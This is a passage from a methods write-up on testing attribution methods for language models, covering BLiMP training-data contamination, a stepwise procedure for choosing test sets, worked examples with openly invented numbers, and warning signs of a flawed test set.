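Warstadt and colleagues released BLiMP in 2019, so its sentences could be in the training data of any recent model. If a model has memorised them, the marked evidence may be incomplete. No one seems to have published a count of BLiMP sentences in a training corpus, so evidence of test sentences appearing in training data has to come from other benchmarks.

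Some web text used for training contains sentences from the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test of what pronouns refer to. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites work in which accuracy fell significantly after researchers minimised this overlap. By contrast, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) searched the training data of OLMo 2 for ANLI, a 2020 benchmark on whether one statement follows from another. It found many of the source passages but only rarely the benchmark's own entries.

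That search wouldn't work for BLiMP, however. It counted a text as found only if 13 consecutive words matched, to exclude coincidental matches with short, common sentences, but a BLiMP sentence such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes" has only nine words. A search for BLiMP would have to accept shorter matches, which is reasonable because nobody is likely to have written that sentence independently. Infini-gram mini, a tool for searching very large collections of text, has a public *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* to which anyone can submit a benchmark.

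*Infini-gram mini* (2025) lists several ways test items get into training text. Some benchmarks take their items from the internet, but a script generated BLiMP's sentences. Blogs and papers also quote test items as examples, including items from BLiMP.

Contamination does not always change a model's behaviour. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that 52% of one question-answering benchmark was contaminated, with almost no effect on the score, but finds a large effect on two others. It may matter whether the answers leaked along with the questions, which is why *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) studies the two cases separately. BLiMP is partly protected against contamination because each pair contains both verb forms, and memorising both sentences equally well would not by itself lead a model to prefer the correct one. Papers that quote only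 the correct sentence weaken this protection.

The high average perplexities that Serrano measured suggest that her three models had not memorised BLiMP on a large scale, because memorised sentences should have low perplexity. The models may still have memorised some sentences, and newer models need their own check. An easy check is to generate new sentences from the same templates and compare their perplexity with that of the published ones. If the published sentences have clearly lower perplexity, the researcher should use the new ones for the test.

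### A procedure for choosing

The arguments for both kinds of test set suggest starting with a fixed set and building a model-specific one only when there is a reason to. The thresholds below are judgements, and a researcher should choose them before looking at any scores.

1. Choose a fixed set whose evidence is of the same kind as in the intended use, with prefixes of similar length. Use a foil in the test only if the explanations will have one.
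2. Keep the sentences where the model scores the target above the foil. If it gets many of them wrong, choose another set. Arad and colleagues use only combinations of model and task with an accuracy of at least 75%.
3. Run every candidate method on the model itself, along with a random order.
4. Divide each score by the random score and require a clear margin, for example a 95% interval that lies entirely below 0.90.
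5. Run all the methods again on a pilot of about 50 in-distribution sentences, including the methods that failed on the fixed set.
6. Build a full model-specific set if the pilot favours a different method, if the winner no longer clears the margin, or if its lead on the fixed set was too small for the pilot to confirm.

When two methods both easily beat chance on both test sets, a small lead for one matters less. Either method would do, and building a full test set would be wasted effort.

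### Two worked cases

All the numbers in this table are invented. They are ratios to the random score, so 1 is chance and lower is better.

| Case | Method | Fixed set, 800 sentences | Pilot, 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide margin | A | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Wide margin | B | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Narrow margin | A | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Narrow margin | B | 0.90 | 0.80 |

If a ratio and the difference between two methods both have a standard deviation of 0.6 across sentences, the 95% intervals are about ±0.04 on the fixed set and ±0.17 in the pilot. A standard deviation of 0.6 corresponds to 0.3 of the prefix when a random order checks half of it.

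In the wide case, method A passes the 0.90 threshold on the fixed set and leads by 0.30. In the pilot, its interval is 0.43 to 0.77, entirely below 0.90, and it leads by 0.28, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.45. The researcher can stop after annotating 50 sentences and use method A.

In the narrow case, method A also meets the threshold on the fixed set, and with 800 sentences its lead of 0.08 is unlikely to be chance. But the pilot is too small to confirm that lead. Even if the kind of text made no difference, method B would come out ahead in about 17% of pilots this size. In this pilot, B does come out ahead, and A's interval extends past 1.

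The researcher therefore needs a full set. Detecting a lead of 0.10 with 80% probability takes about 280 sentences, by the formula used earlier for Serrano's results. These should not include the pilot sentences, because the researcher built the full set partly in response to the pilot's result, and counting them again would favour method B. Suppose that 300 new sentences give 0.95 for method A and 0.81 for method B, each with an interval of ±0.07. Only method B meets the threshold, so the fixed set would have led to the wrong choice.

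The procedure gives a different outcome for each model when applied to Serrano's scores on agreement, with her model-written sentences standing in for a pilot of 50. For Mistral, gradient norm has a ratio of 0.60 on BLiMP and 0.47 on the model's own sentences, so the researcher could stop. For Llama 2, gradient norm's ratio of 0.77 would have an interval reaching 0.94, so the researcher would need a full set. For OLMo, neither method meets the threshold on either kind of sentence, so the sensible next step is to try another method, such as erasure.

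### Signs of a bad choice

If every method scores close to random, the problem may be the test set rather than the methods, for example because the annotation misses a cue. It's worth checking accuracy and reading the words the methods rank first in about twenty sentences before concluding that none of the methods work.

A ranking of methods that flips between random halves of the data is another warning sign. Two equally good methods will swap places between independent halves about half the time, so you can't conclude much from one flip, and it's better to repeat the split many times. Splitting by sentence pattern or prefix length shows whether the ranking depends on the kind of example. If one method wins on short prefixes and the other on long ones, the overall winner depends on how many of each the set contains.

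A third sign is that the top-scoring method nearly always marks the last token before the target, as gradient × input without a foil probably did for GPT-2 on determiners. The researcher can check for this by adding a baseline that ranks tokens by how close they are to the target. If a method doesn't beat this baseline, the test hasn't shown that the method finds evidence. The test can't show this for any method if the evidence is always the last token before the target.
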